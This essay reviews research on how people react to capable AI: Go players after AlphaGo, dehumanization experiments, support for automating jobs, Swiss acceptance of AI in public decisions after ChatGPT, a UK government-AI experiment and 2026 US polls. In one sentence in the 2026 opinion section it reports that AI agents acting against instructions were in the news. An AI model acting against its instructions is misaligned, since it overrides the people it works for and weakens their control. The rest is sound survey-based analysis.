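Lee said that AlphaGo had made him question whether the moves he knew were right, and realise that "I must study Go more". Players let a machine correct their judgement, which is a form of following advice. But they still made every decision at the board, and they appear to have become better at it.

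The match therefore produced both alarm and adoption within a short time, but largely in different people, since the 22 interviewees were not the professionals whose moves improved. Grundke's second experiment is better evidence that both can rise in the same people, because those who lost to the AI on average felt more threatened by it and were more willing to work with it.

### When superiority repels and when it attracts

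Experiments support only some of the conditions that might determine which of these reactions people have. Human likeness is one, but the evidence comes from a single experiment with two robots. The reaction may also depend on how far the machine surpasses people. PsyPost describes an experiment in which a robot with extreme abilities led people to see humans as more human. Identity threat might also fade by itself. Xu et al. (2025) start from the idea that people who see robots as capable of thinking and acting may treat those capacities as less important to being human, in order to keep feeling distinct. If so, people could stop feeling threatened by a machine without rejecting it or finding fault in it.

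The stakes also seem to matter. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) found that people were reluctant to rely on AI advice in high-stakes decisions, which they attribute to a feeling of threat to the self. Losing priority in a €25 prize draw is a very small threat by comparison. Grundke's participants might have been less welcoming if the AI had beaten them at something they cared about, but that is a guess until an experiment varies both the stakes and the winner.

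Superior or surprising performance can also attract people who know little about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in data from several countries and six further studies, that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. Neither a higher opinion of AI's capability nor less fear of its effect on humanity explained their greater receptivity.

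Who benefits from the machine's performance probably matters a lot, but none of these experiments tested it. In Grundke's, the machine's answers counted towards a shared goal with the participant. When an employer buys a better machine, the employee may bear all of the risk without benefiting. We would expect people to be drawn to a superior machine in the first case and put off by it in the second, even if the machine and its results were the same.

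People may also react differently as users and as citizens. The superior android reduced support for publicly funded research, while the superior AI in Grundke's second experiment increased willingness to work with it. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the machines and the participants were different. But a translator could reasonably use AI every day because it translates better than she does, and for the same reason want laws that stop it from replacing her. An experiment could test this by having people lose to an AI, then asking whether they would use it and how much authority it should have.

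## Capable machines and the belief that people can be replaced

That translator believes a machine can do her job, but not that it should. Someone else might believe that human translators are worth less because a machine can do their work. Any of these three beliefs could lead a person to say that people are "replaceable", but none of them implies the others. A hospital manager might think an AI could do a nurse's paperwork and value the nurse no less for it. A shop owner might replace his cashiers because machines are cheaper, while thinking as highly of cashiers as before.

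Most studies measure only one of these beliefs.

### Believing that a machine can do the job

Watching an AI work can quickly change people's minds about its ability. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 amateurs each design three simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. The participants then stated how much they would pay to play one another's games, and the designers earned those amounts. Another 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers, only designed games. Two-thirds of the amateurs also watched an AI redesign a game with no human input.

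Before seeing the AI's work, the amateurs predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents more for their own game than for the AI's, and the professionals predicted 17 cents more. Once they read the AI's idea for a game, designers expected the AI's game to do better than theirs, and they were right. In the amateur group, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for a game the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one a person had designed.

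Conlon and Schwardmann randomized whether and when the amateurs watched the AI, so they could also measure how watching affected people's feelings about their work. Pride in later games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), and enjoyment of the work didn't detectably change. So people came to see the machine as better than them, but felt at most slightly less proud of what they had made. Being less proud of a game is also very different from thinking less of game designers.

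Buyers' choices in the experiment suggest that AI could take over game design without anyone approving, though nobody had to say whether it should. Buyers would pay about 7 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game, and about 6 cents more when they did. Telling them that the human designer would receive their money made no detectable difference. These were one-minute games at very low prices, and people may care more about who wrote their favourite novel. Still, if customers choose on quality alone, a company could replace its designers even though most customers would oppose this in a survey.

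### Whether emotional AI makes people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied whether a capable machine lowers people's opinion of other people. They use "dehumanization" to mean seeing others as having less of a mind, for example as shallow, mechanical or unsophisticated, which is milder than hatred.

Kim and McGill theorize that when a machine seems to understand and express feelings, it looks more like a human, so people start to judge humans and machines by the same standard. People still rate the machine well below a human, and their rating of humans falls towards that of the machine. Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization". If the machine is too unlike a human, they expect people to set it apart and see humans as more human by contrast.

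They ran five main experiments online. In the table, a positive effect size (Cohen's d) means that people who saw the more emotional AI had a lower opinion of humans or supported treating workers worse.

| Participants | More emotional AI vs less emotional AI | What people rated | Average ratings | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing vs doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 vs 2.64 | 0.38 |
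| 451, ordinary robot | Same videos | Dehumanization (1–7) | 3.32 vs 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 451, robot with superhuman vision | Same videos | Dehumanization (1–7) | 2.83 vs 3.16 | −0.37 |
| 651 | Therapy program vs survey-analysis program | Dehumanization (1–7) | 3.12 vs 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 280 | Article on AI's emotional skill vs its limits | Humanness of a typical person (0–100) | 77.8 vs 83.4 | 0.27 |
| 331 | Customer service assistant that adapts to feelings vs one that summarises | Humanness of a human operator (0–100) | 83.7 vs 88.3 | 0.23 |

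The second and third rows are halves of one experiment. In the first experiment, the harsh treatment was replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. People thought the robot was about equally advanced in both videos, so the difference probably wasn't due to the dancing robot seeming more advanced.

The last two experiments also measured how human the AI seemed. People who read about AI's emotional skill placed it at 41 on a scale from a mindless object (0) to a mature human (100), compared with 27 among those who read about its limits. Both groups then read about working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they would want if they won a prize draw. Of those who had read about AI's emotional skill, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of the others. In the customer service experiment,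 37% of those who read about the more emotional assistant gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff, compared with 50% of the others.

The effects are small, and several are barely statistically significant. Both choices also have other plausible explanations. An article praising AI could make people fonder of a technology company like Amazon. In the customer service experiment, the description of the less emotional assistant mentioned passing customers on to a human operator, which may have reminded people of the staff. Kim and McGill did find the chain they had predicted, in which seeing AI as more human leads people to see other people as less human and treat workers worse. But judging by their published coefficients, this chain explains less than a tenth of the difference in either choice.

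None of the five experiments included a group that saw no AI. The article on AI's limits focused on the empathy that only humans have, so the difference between the groups may come from this article raising people's opinion of humans rather than the other article lowering it.

The results are more reassuring about AI that merely performs well, which did not detectably make people seem less human. In the experiment with 651 people, a third group read about a medical program that produced diagnoses and treatment plans from scans and doctors' conversations. People thought this program was better at planning and thinking than the survey program, but the medical group's dehumanization score was 2.92, not detectably different from the survey group's 2.86.

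Abilities beyond the human range reversed the effect. Half the people in the second experiment also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. Among them, the dancing robot led to less dehumanization than the parkour robot. Adding superhuman vision to the dancing robot reduced dehumanization from 3.32 to 2.83, while adding it to the parkour robot made no detectable difference.

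These experiments are weak evidence that seeing AI outperform humans makes people value each other more. The robot had X-ray vision, which no human employee has, so it was not outperforming anyone at their job. An AI that wrote better condolence letters than most people would both seem emotional and outperform humans, and these experiments don't show which would matter more.

The five experiments also don't cover replacement. The workers in every scenario keep their jobs, but other people's concern for how they are treated changes. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) recommends that companies stress AI's nonhuman abilities and tell customers explicitly when they are dealing with a person. The second experiment somewhat supports stressing nonhuman abilities, but nobody in the five experiments was reminded that they were dealing with a person.

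### Seeing art made by AI

Art is a harder test because many people think only humans can make it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed US participants one of three pictures, all made with the image generator Midjourney. They told 157 people that an AI had made the picture and 159 that a human artist had. A third group of 154 saw no picture. All three groups then answered the same questions about AI and careers in the arts.

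| Rating (1–7) | Told AI made it | Told a human made it | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can plan and control itself | 2.70 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| AI can feel | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| AI counts as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| AI threatens jobs and safety | 4.59 | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| AI threatens human identity | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Art is a good career | 5.63 | 5.89 | 5.47 |

The AI group did not differ significantly from either of the other two groups on any measure, including how positive people were about art careers. The samples were large enough that seeing the AI's picture is unlikely to have raised either kind of threat by more than about 0.4 points. The only significant difference in the table is that people who thought they had seen a human's picture were more positive about art careers than people who had seen nothing.

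But the picture was a weak demonstration of AI's ability. People liked it less when they thought an AI had made it (4.32 compared with 4.93), so few would have concluded that AI had outdone human artists. Within the AI group, those who liked the picture more were much more willing to call AI an artist (a correlation of 0.49) and saw it as slightly less of a threat to jobs and safety. Malecki and colleagues suggest that AI art may have to impress people before it changes their views. It's also possible that people who already liked AI rated its picture more generously.

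Malecki and colleagues cite experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which perceived threat did increase. A text attributed to ChatGPT made people see AI as more of a threat to jobs and to human identity, and music and artworks attributed to AI increased the perceived threat to identity. So the null result for threat may not apply to every kind of AI output.

### Whether people want machines to take the job

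A 2025 survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, comes closest to testing whether better performance makes people approve of replacement. They asked 2,357 US adults about a sample of jobs drawn from 940 occupations. Participants rated each job twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the job better than humans at lower cost. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

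This is a large shift, and it suggests that much of the opposition to replacing workers is really doubt about whether AI is good enough. Some jobs stayed off-limits however good the AI was, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. People who object to an AI priest presumably aren't worried about its accuracy. Support for AI as an aid to human workers was almost universal, at 94–96% according to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

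A real demonstration would probably change fewer minds than the survey question did. The question described an AI that was better at the whole job, while a demonstration would cover only a few tasks, and people could still doubt the AI's ability at the rest. The question also described the AI as cheaper, so some of the increase may be due to price. And because the same people answered both versions, they could easily have guessed that their second answer was supposed to differ from their first.

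Few people want to hand over everything when they think about today's AI and particular tasks. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people chose complete automation in 10.4% of responses about medicine and physical health, 11.1% about work and 10.0% about mental health.

A machine may be less welcome than a person even if it matches people perfectly. In one of six experiments in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), 201 people saw a picture of a woman described as a health shop employee. Half read that she was a robot of the near future, indistinguishable from a human and able to do everything human employees can do at work. They rated the prospect of shopping there 5.27 out of 10, while those who thought she was human rated it 6.83 (d = −0.69). They also gave the robot 1.72 out of 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, while the other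 group gave the human 7.01.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots aren't biological. Some participants may not have believed the description, since the rating of the shop included whether the employee would serve customers well. But another experiment suggests that a good first impression doesn't help much. People in one group rated an employee they believed was human, learned that she was a robot, and then rated her again. Their second rating averaged 5.53, about the same as the 5.67 from people who had known from the start and well below the 6.44 for a human.

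Not everyone preferred humans. When participants knew from the start that the employee was a robot, the 35% who objected least to treating robots as equals rated her about as highly as a human employee.

People also became more comfortable with robot employees when they thought robots could have minds. De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could be conscious or that they couldn't. Those who heard that they could were more comfortable with a robot working in a shop (5.11 out of 10, compared with 3.88), even though they thought the robot blurred the line between humans and machines more. In Kim and McGill's experiments, AI that seemed to have more of a mind made people seem less human. Seeming to have a mind might therefore make a machine more acceptable as an employee and its human colleagues less valued, but nobody has measured both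 effects in the same people.

The buyers in the games experiment showed no such preference for humans. They were spending real money, while De Freitas and colleagues' participants only imagined a shop. Buying a game also doesn't involve dealing with whoever made it, and people may care more about keeping humans in jobs that involve meeting customers.

### When the job is one's own

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a firm replacing its staff with either robots or other people. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% preferred human replacements when other people's jobs were at stake, but only 40% did when the job was their own.

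Losing a job to a robot hurts people's pride less than losing it to another person, because people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), from the Technical University of Munich, covers 11 studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in total and reports the same pattern among people who had recently lost their jobs. The pattern also held in part when the human replacement relied on AI, since losing a job to such a person hurt less than losing it to someone without AI.

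This helps fill a gap in Grundke's experiments, in which nobody lost to a human. Losing to a human might well have felt worse than losing to a machine.

But a worker can prefer a robot successor without approving of automation. The scenarios assumed that someone would lose the job, and the worker may strongly object to losing it at all. Granulo and colleagues also found that people saw robots as a bigger threat than other workers to their economic future. A bookkeeper could feel less humiliated by losing her job to software than to another person, but worry more about finding a new one.

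### Fear of replacement, and the language that describes AI

*What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Stories can make people more afraid of being replaced by AI without showing them that it can do their jobs well. In a randomized experiment with 314 people, *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* found that stories about AI controlling humans made people more anxious about losing their jobs to it. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. A survey of 1,189 people also found a link between believing that AI controls humans and worrying about being replaced, although the survey can't show which causes which.

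The way people talk about AI could have a similar effect. Critics often argue that saying a program "thinks" or "decides" makes it seem more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They had 718 people read articles about chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles described the systems in human terms, and the others gave the same information without doing so. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

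Before and after reading, all participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans might lose control of it. Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and, in a separate question, whether participants would prefer the AI. Few other studies distinguish between believing a machine can do a job and wanting it to.

Humanlike language made little or no difference. With the two technologies combined, there was evidence against a meaningful effect on every outcome except whether AI would match teachers, where the data were inconclusive. The study tested only a single reading session, so years of hearing that AI "thinks" could still have an effect.

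The warnings made people much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. The combined score for replacing human work barely moved. Its Bayes factor was about 7, meaning the data were about seven times as likely if the warnings had no effect on that score as if they had one.

That appears to conflict with the experiment on anxiety, but people can become more afraid of losing their jobs without thinking it any more likely. Hou and colleagues' score also combined beliefs about AI's ability with preferences for using it. A frightening article could plausibly make people think AI is more capable but want to use it less, and the two changes would cancel out in the score.

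### How little evidence connects ability to replacement

None of these studies had participants see a machine outperform a human at a job and then say whether it should replace the human. The table shows what each study tested.

| Study | What people saw or read | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An AI designing a real game | Whether the machine can do the job |
| Kim and McGill | Videos and descriptions of emotional AI | Whether people seem less human |
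| Malecki and colleagues | A picture they believed an AI had made | AI's mind and threat, and the appeal of art careers |
| Friis and Riley | A description of AI as better and cheaper | Whether AI should do the job |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A description of a robot as equal to a human | Whether people would welcome it as an employee |
| Granulo and colleagues | A firm replacing its staff | Who should take the job if someone must |
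| *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* | Stories of AI controlling humans | Fear of losing a job to AI |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles about AI | Whether AI will match workers, and whether people would prefer it |

Even together, these results don't show that people convinced by a demonstration that AI is better will approve of replacing workers. The designers who changed their minds about the AI's games never said whether it should replace designers, and the people who approved of more automation had only imagined an AI that was better and cheaper. There is even less evidence that people approve of replacement because they have come to value workers less, since the medical program didn't make people seem any less human.

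A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch an AI outperform a worker, watch the worker outperform the AI, or watch neither. They could then ask separately how good the AI is, how much participants value the worker, and who should do the job. To give the last answer real consequences, they could let participants decide whether the worker gets paid for another shift.

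## Public decisions: acceptance of AI in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

A shopper who dislikes robot staff can go to another shop, but a prisoner is bound by the decision on his release even if he objects to an AI making it. For decisions like this, whether the public accepts AI matters more than whether one person would use it.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was probably the largest demonstration of AI capability the public had ever seen. By chance, a Swiss team had surveyed people about AI in public decisions earlier that year. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman et al., 2025) compares the answers of 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 with those of 1,488 adults in July and August 2023. Both samples were representative of the Swiss population by age, gender, language, education and political orientation.

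Participants first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. They were told to ignore fictional machines that surpass human intelligence. They then considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

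### Four levels of human control

Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an AI to make each decision. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, while the share who answered "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. The shares who chose the three answers in between hardly changed.

Participants also chose which of four levels of human control was best for each decision. The levels correspond roughly to decision authority, delegation, following advice and doing without AI.

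| Best way to decide | Closest way of ceding control | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Decision authority | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and steps in if necessary | Delegation | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | Following advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | None | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Hardly anyone in Switzerland wanted AI to decide alone in either year, and the small fall in that answer could be chance. Support clearly rose for humans deciding without AI, even as an assistant, and fell for AI decisions that a human checks. Two-thirds still favoured some combination of human and AI.

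### Which decisions, and whose opinions, changed

Opinions depended heavily on the decision. Around 40% of participants found AI entirely acceptable for spotting fake news, while about 3% would let it end a patient's therapy without human oversight. By 2023, roughly 40% wanted humans alone to make serious decisions such as ending therapy or releasing a prisoner.

Preference for human control grew more than average for two financial decisions, setting insurance premiums and granting loans. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (humans alone), the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Based on the answers in the table, the average across all seven decisions rose from about 2.72 to 2.86, so these two account for about half of the total increase. Job interviews were a partial exception, as the share of people who would let an AI choose the candidates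 under human supervision rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%.

In the caption to their main chart, Baumann and colleagues report a statistically significant fall in acceptance for four of the seven decisions, but in the text they report five. Their tables don't show which count is right, because they test only the change in each answer averaged over all seven decisions and the differences between groups of people within one year. The wish for human control rose significantly for five decisions, so the researchers may have confused the two results in the text. It is safest to conclude only that acceptance fell significantly for at least four.

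The two medical decisions were probably among them. Acceptance fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for each, when the averages for men and women are combined, and the published standard errors suggest that falls of this size are unlikely to be chance. But there were large differences between groups.

| Acceptance of AI (1–5) | Diagnosis, 2022 | Diagnosis, 2023 | Ending therapy, 2022 | Ending therapy, 2023 |
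|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 | 2.11 | 1.68 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 2.03 |

Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. Acceptance of AI diagnosis fell more among people with the least education (from 2.68 to 2.40) than among university graduates (from 2.97 to 2.92).

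The difference between French and German speakers is the most informative of these. The share who wanted humans alone to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. ChatGPT was the same product in both regions, so its abilities can't easily explain why opinion moved so much further in one. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the media in the two regions presented AI differently, though they didn't analyse the coverage.

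### Why ChatGPT may not be the cause

The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind. Weighting the answers makes the samples alike in age, gender, language, education and politics, but they could still differ in other ways. For example, people who worry about AI may have been more willing to finish a survey about it in 2023, when it was in the news, than in 2022.

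The study also had no group unexposed to ChatGPT, since by mid-2023, 96% of participants had heard of it and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues don't report whether participants who had tried it were more or less accepting of AI than those who hadn't.

In the same 17 months, AI's share of Swiss news coverage rose sharply, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Many stories were about chatbots inventing facts or showing bias, and Baumann and colleagues think this coverage contributed to the fall in acceptance. People who read these stories but never used ChatGPT learned more about AI's failures than about its successes. With only two surveys, it's also impossible to tell a sudden drop after ChatGPT from a slow decline that had begun years earlier.

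Participants may also have understood "AI" differently in the two surveys, although both used the same definition. In 2022 they might have pictured the software that recommends products on Amazon, and in 2023 a chatbot. Someone who has heard that chatbots make up court cases could be less willing to accept AI in prisons, even though a program that predicts reoffending would work quite differently.

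Above all, ChatGPT didn't show anyone that AI makes better decisions about loans or prisoners than humans do, and the survey gave respondents no information about the AI's accuracy. In the Harvard survey of 940 occupations, support for automation nearly doubled when people imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than humans. Some of the Swiss who rejected AI may have doubted that it was good enough. So the Swiss results show that a spectacular public demonstration of AI doesn't guarantee wider acceptance, but they are only weak evidence that the demonstration put people off.

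### American opinion before ChatGPT

Opinions can also change without any demonstration. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 to rate their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 to 4.

| Technology | Support in 2018 | Support in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
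| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Horowitz and colleagues point out that nothing happened to these technologies in the meantime that most people would have noticed. Yet support for cyber defence fell by about 0.2 points. Swiss acceptance of AI diagnosis fell by the same amount after ChatGPT, but on a longer scale. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but it shows that a fall as large as the Swiss one can happen without an event like ChatGPT.

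The surveys also tested whether people who are more familiar with AI support it more. Horowitz and colleagues scored each participant in the 2020 survey from 0 to 5 on their use and knowledge of AI. High scorers supported autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence more than low scorers did, by 6% to 10%, but were no more supportive of autonomous weapons. Participants' use of AI explained most of this difference. Those who could identify what counts as machine learning were no more supportive than those who couldn't, although the questions may have been too hard to tell the two groups apart.

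Horowitz and colleagues expected people to accept AI more readily for tasks they already leave to someone else. Ride-hailing provided a test, since passengers already let someone else drive. Over 60% of people who had used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and other factors. But people without a driving licence, who also depend on others to drive them, were not clearly more supportive than drivers. Autonomous surgery was also no more popular than autonomous vehicles, although nearly everyone leaves surgery to someone else. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that surgery differs because a patient under anaesthetic has no choice about delegating and can't take the task back, while a passenger can ask the driver to stop.

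Participants generally supported these technologies for society more than they were willing to use them themselves. This is the opposite of the translator who uses AI every day but wants laws to stop it from replacing her. The difference probably depends on who bears the risk. Someone can support autonomous surgery because it might shorten waiting lists and still want a human surgeon for her own operation.

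The American finding that users are more supportive is compatible with the Swiss finding that acceptance fell while millions of people were starting to use AI. The first compares users with non-users at one time, and the second compares a whole population at two times. If enthusiasts take up a technology first, users will be more favourable than non-users even if using it changes nobody's mind.

### Describing AI as better at a government's work

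An experiment can avoid many of these problems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 UK adults read three short descriptions of how their country might process tax returns, approve welfare benefits and decide on bail. For each description, they randomly assigned participants to one of five versions.

The first version described human officials performing poorly. Tax staff made mistakes because the work was tedious, welfare applications took four to six weeks, and tired or biased judges treated similar defendants differently. In the second version, an AI did the work better, checking tax returns in seconds, deciding welfare applications in days and assessing every defendant by the same standards.

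The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a problem:

- **Dependency:** the state had lost the human expertise to check the AI or to manage without it. In the tax version, it had laid off many of its auditors, and the rest couldn't find the cause of a systematic error.
- **Contestability:** people could hardly challenge a decision. In the tax and welfare versions, overworked officials approved most of the AI's decisions without review, and the AI also handled the first appeal.
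- **Assessability:** nobody outside the company that made the AI knew how it reached its decisions, and the company refused to say.

After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense of losing control, for example whether they felt that anonymous forces made the decisions that affected their lives.

| Version | Trust in government (1–7) | Sense of losing control (1–7) |
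|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading that an AI outperformed officials therefore made people trust the government more but feel less in control. Adding any one of the problems more than cancelled the gain in trust and increased the sense of losing control by nearly another point.

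Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Of those who had read about human officials, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who had read only about the AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues think the second figure is lower because the description largely satisfied the demand for AI, not because willingness to delegate collapsed. Someone who has just read that an AI checks every tax return has less reason to ask for more AI than someone who has read about officials checking decimal points by hand. The question therefore measures whether people want to go further, and is a poor measure of whether they accept what the AI already does. The answers to the other three versions are easier to interpret, since 66% to 71% of those participants wanted less AI.

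The type of decision mattered here too. Based on the published statistical models, an estimated 55% of participants wanted more AI in welfare after reading about human officials, compared with 45% in tax and only 32% in bail decisions. Welfare was also where the AI's benefits increased trust most, by 0.67 points, compared with about 0.4 for tax and bail. The evidence that AI reduces control and trust is weaker in welfare, although Wuttke and colleagues describe their results as consistent across all three areas. In welfare, the benefits alone didn't clearly increase the sense of losing control (p = 0.056), and neither dependency nor contestability clearly reduced trust below its level with human officials. People may tolerate more from an AI in welfare if they imagine it getting them money they need in days instead of six weeks.

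This is one of the few experiments that describe an AI as better than humans at public work and then measure something close to consent. But it doesn't show that people trust AI because it is AI, since no version described human officials with the same strengths or faults. Officials who had become equally fast and consistent might have increased trust just as much. A welfare office run by humans could also make people feel powerless if it never explained its refusals and took a year to hear appeals.

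The descriptions of the three problems also included more than risks. In the tax version about dependency, the AI had already made systematic errors, and several descriptions used strong language, such as calling the tax authority a dehumanised bureaucracy. Participants were probably reacting partly to the failures and the tone. They also answered questions about their real government minutes after imagining a fictional one, so the effects may not last.

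Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI because it works, people like the results, and the government uses more of it until everyone notices that officials can no longer check or replace it. Trust then falls below where it started. The experiment supports the parts of this story about how people react to each description. It can't show that people would actually go through the stages in order, because each participant read only one version for each area and had no time to get used to the AI. People who have enjoyed quick tax refunds for five years may be more forgiving than people who read about the refunds and the problems together.

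### Opinion in 2026

By September 2026, AI had solved famous mathematical problems, and AI agents that acted against instructions were in the news. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults from the end of that month, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said the same about the government promoting technological innovation.

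Americans' general view of AI changed less over the past year than AI itself did. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same figure Wheeler and colleagues cite from a 2025 Pew survey. Young adults, however, had become more concerned.

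The most useful poll for this question, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), also compares how good Americans thought AI was in 2023 and in 2026. The share who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this decline was matched by a rise in the share who thought AI was about as good as people. The share who thought it was better barely changed, except for helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

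Over the same three years, the share who thought AI did more harm than good barely changed, from 40% to 39%, despite a drop to 31% by 2025. So Americans came to think somewhat more highly of AI's abilities without becoming more favourable to it overall. These opinions can move separately. A truck driver who decides that AI can drive as well as he does, for example, has reason to worry about his job. In the same poll, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

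Gallup's figures also show how little of AI's progress had reached the public. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, Americans on the whole still thought AI did worse than people. A remarkable proof of a famous theorem may not affect what most people think of AI as a doctor or a driver, because they can't judge the proof and will never need one. The polls therefore can't show how the public would react if most people believed AI was better than humans at such jobs.

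Politics affects opinion too. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Both groups are exposed to the same AI systems, so what the systems can do cannot explain most of the gap.

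Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would give it an unsupervised final say over who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted to keep AI out altogether. About as few people in Switzerland would have given AI full authority in 2023. The share of Americans who would exclude it is much larger than the Swiss average of 26%, though the Swiss questions included easier cases such as fake news.

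Swiss users similarly distinguish between AI's usefulness to them and its effect on society. In a survey by mediachange.ch (2025), 71% of regular users said AI helped them complete tasks more efficiently, but only 35% expected it to improve life overall.

Seeing other people use AI may improve opinions of it less than using it does. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen someone use AI but had never used it themselves, 62% did. As with ride-hailing, though, the order of events is unclear, because people who have seen AI used and still haven't tried it may have disliked it from the start.

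### Choosing between AI and politicians

Elected politicians, whom many people distrust, now make some of the decisions that AI might take over. Asking survey respondents whether AI or politicians would make better decisions measures their opinions of both at once. Suppose a voter rates politicians' decisions 5 out of 10 and AI's 4. If a corruption scandal lowers her rating of politicians to 3, she will prefer AI, even though she has learned nothing about it and still rates it only 4.

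Support for AI over politicians could therefore rise because AI has impressed people, because politicians have disappointed them, or both. A voter who picks AI over a politician may still have a low opinion of the AI's decisions, like the participants who chose an AI to redistribute money but rated it less fair than a human.

Answers to such a question could reflect distrust of government and political parties, which is common. Wuttke and colleagues' participants who read about human officials rated their trust in the government well below the middle of the scale on average. In the September poll of Americans, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do the better job and 21% the Republicans.

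Researchers could separate people's opinions of AI from their opinions of politicians by asking them to rate each, or by randomly showing some people a story about an AI's success and others a story about a politician's failure. They could also offer a third choice, such as judges or independent experts. If most of AI's supporters switched to the experts, their original answer would have reflected a low opinion of politicians.

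Distrust of politicians doesn't necessarily make people want AI to govern. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, and about 80% wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Since these shares add up to 119%, at least 19% of adults, or about half of those who trusted neither party, must have given both answers. The true share is probably higher.

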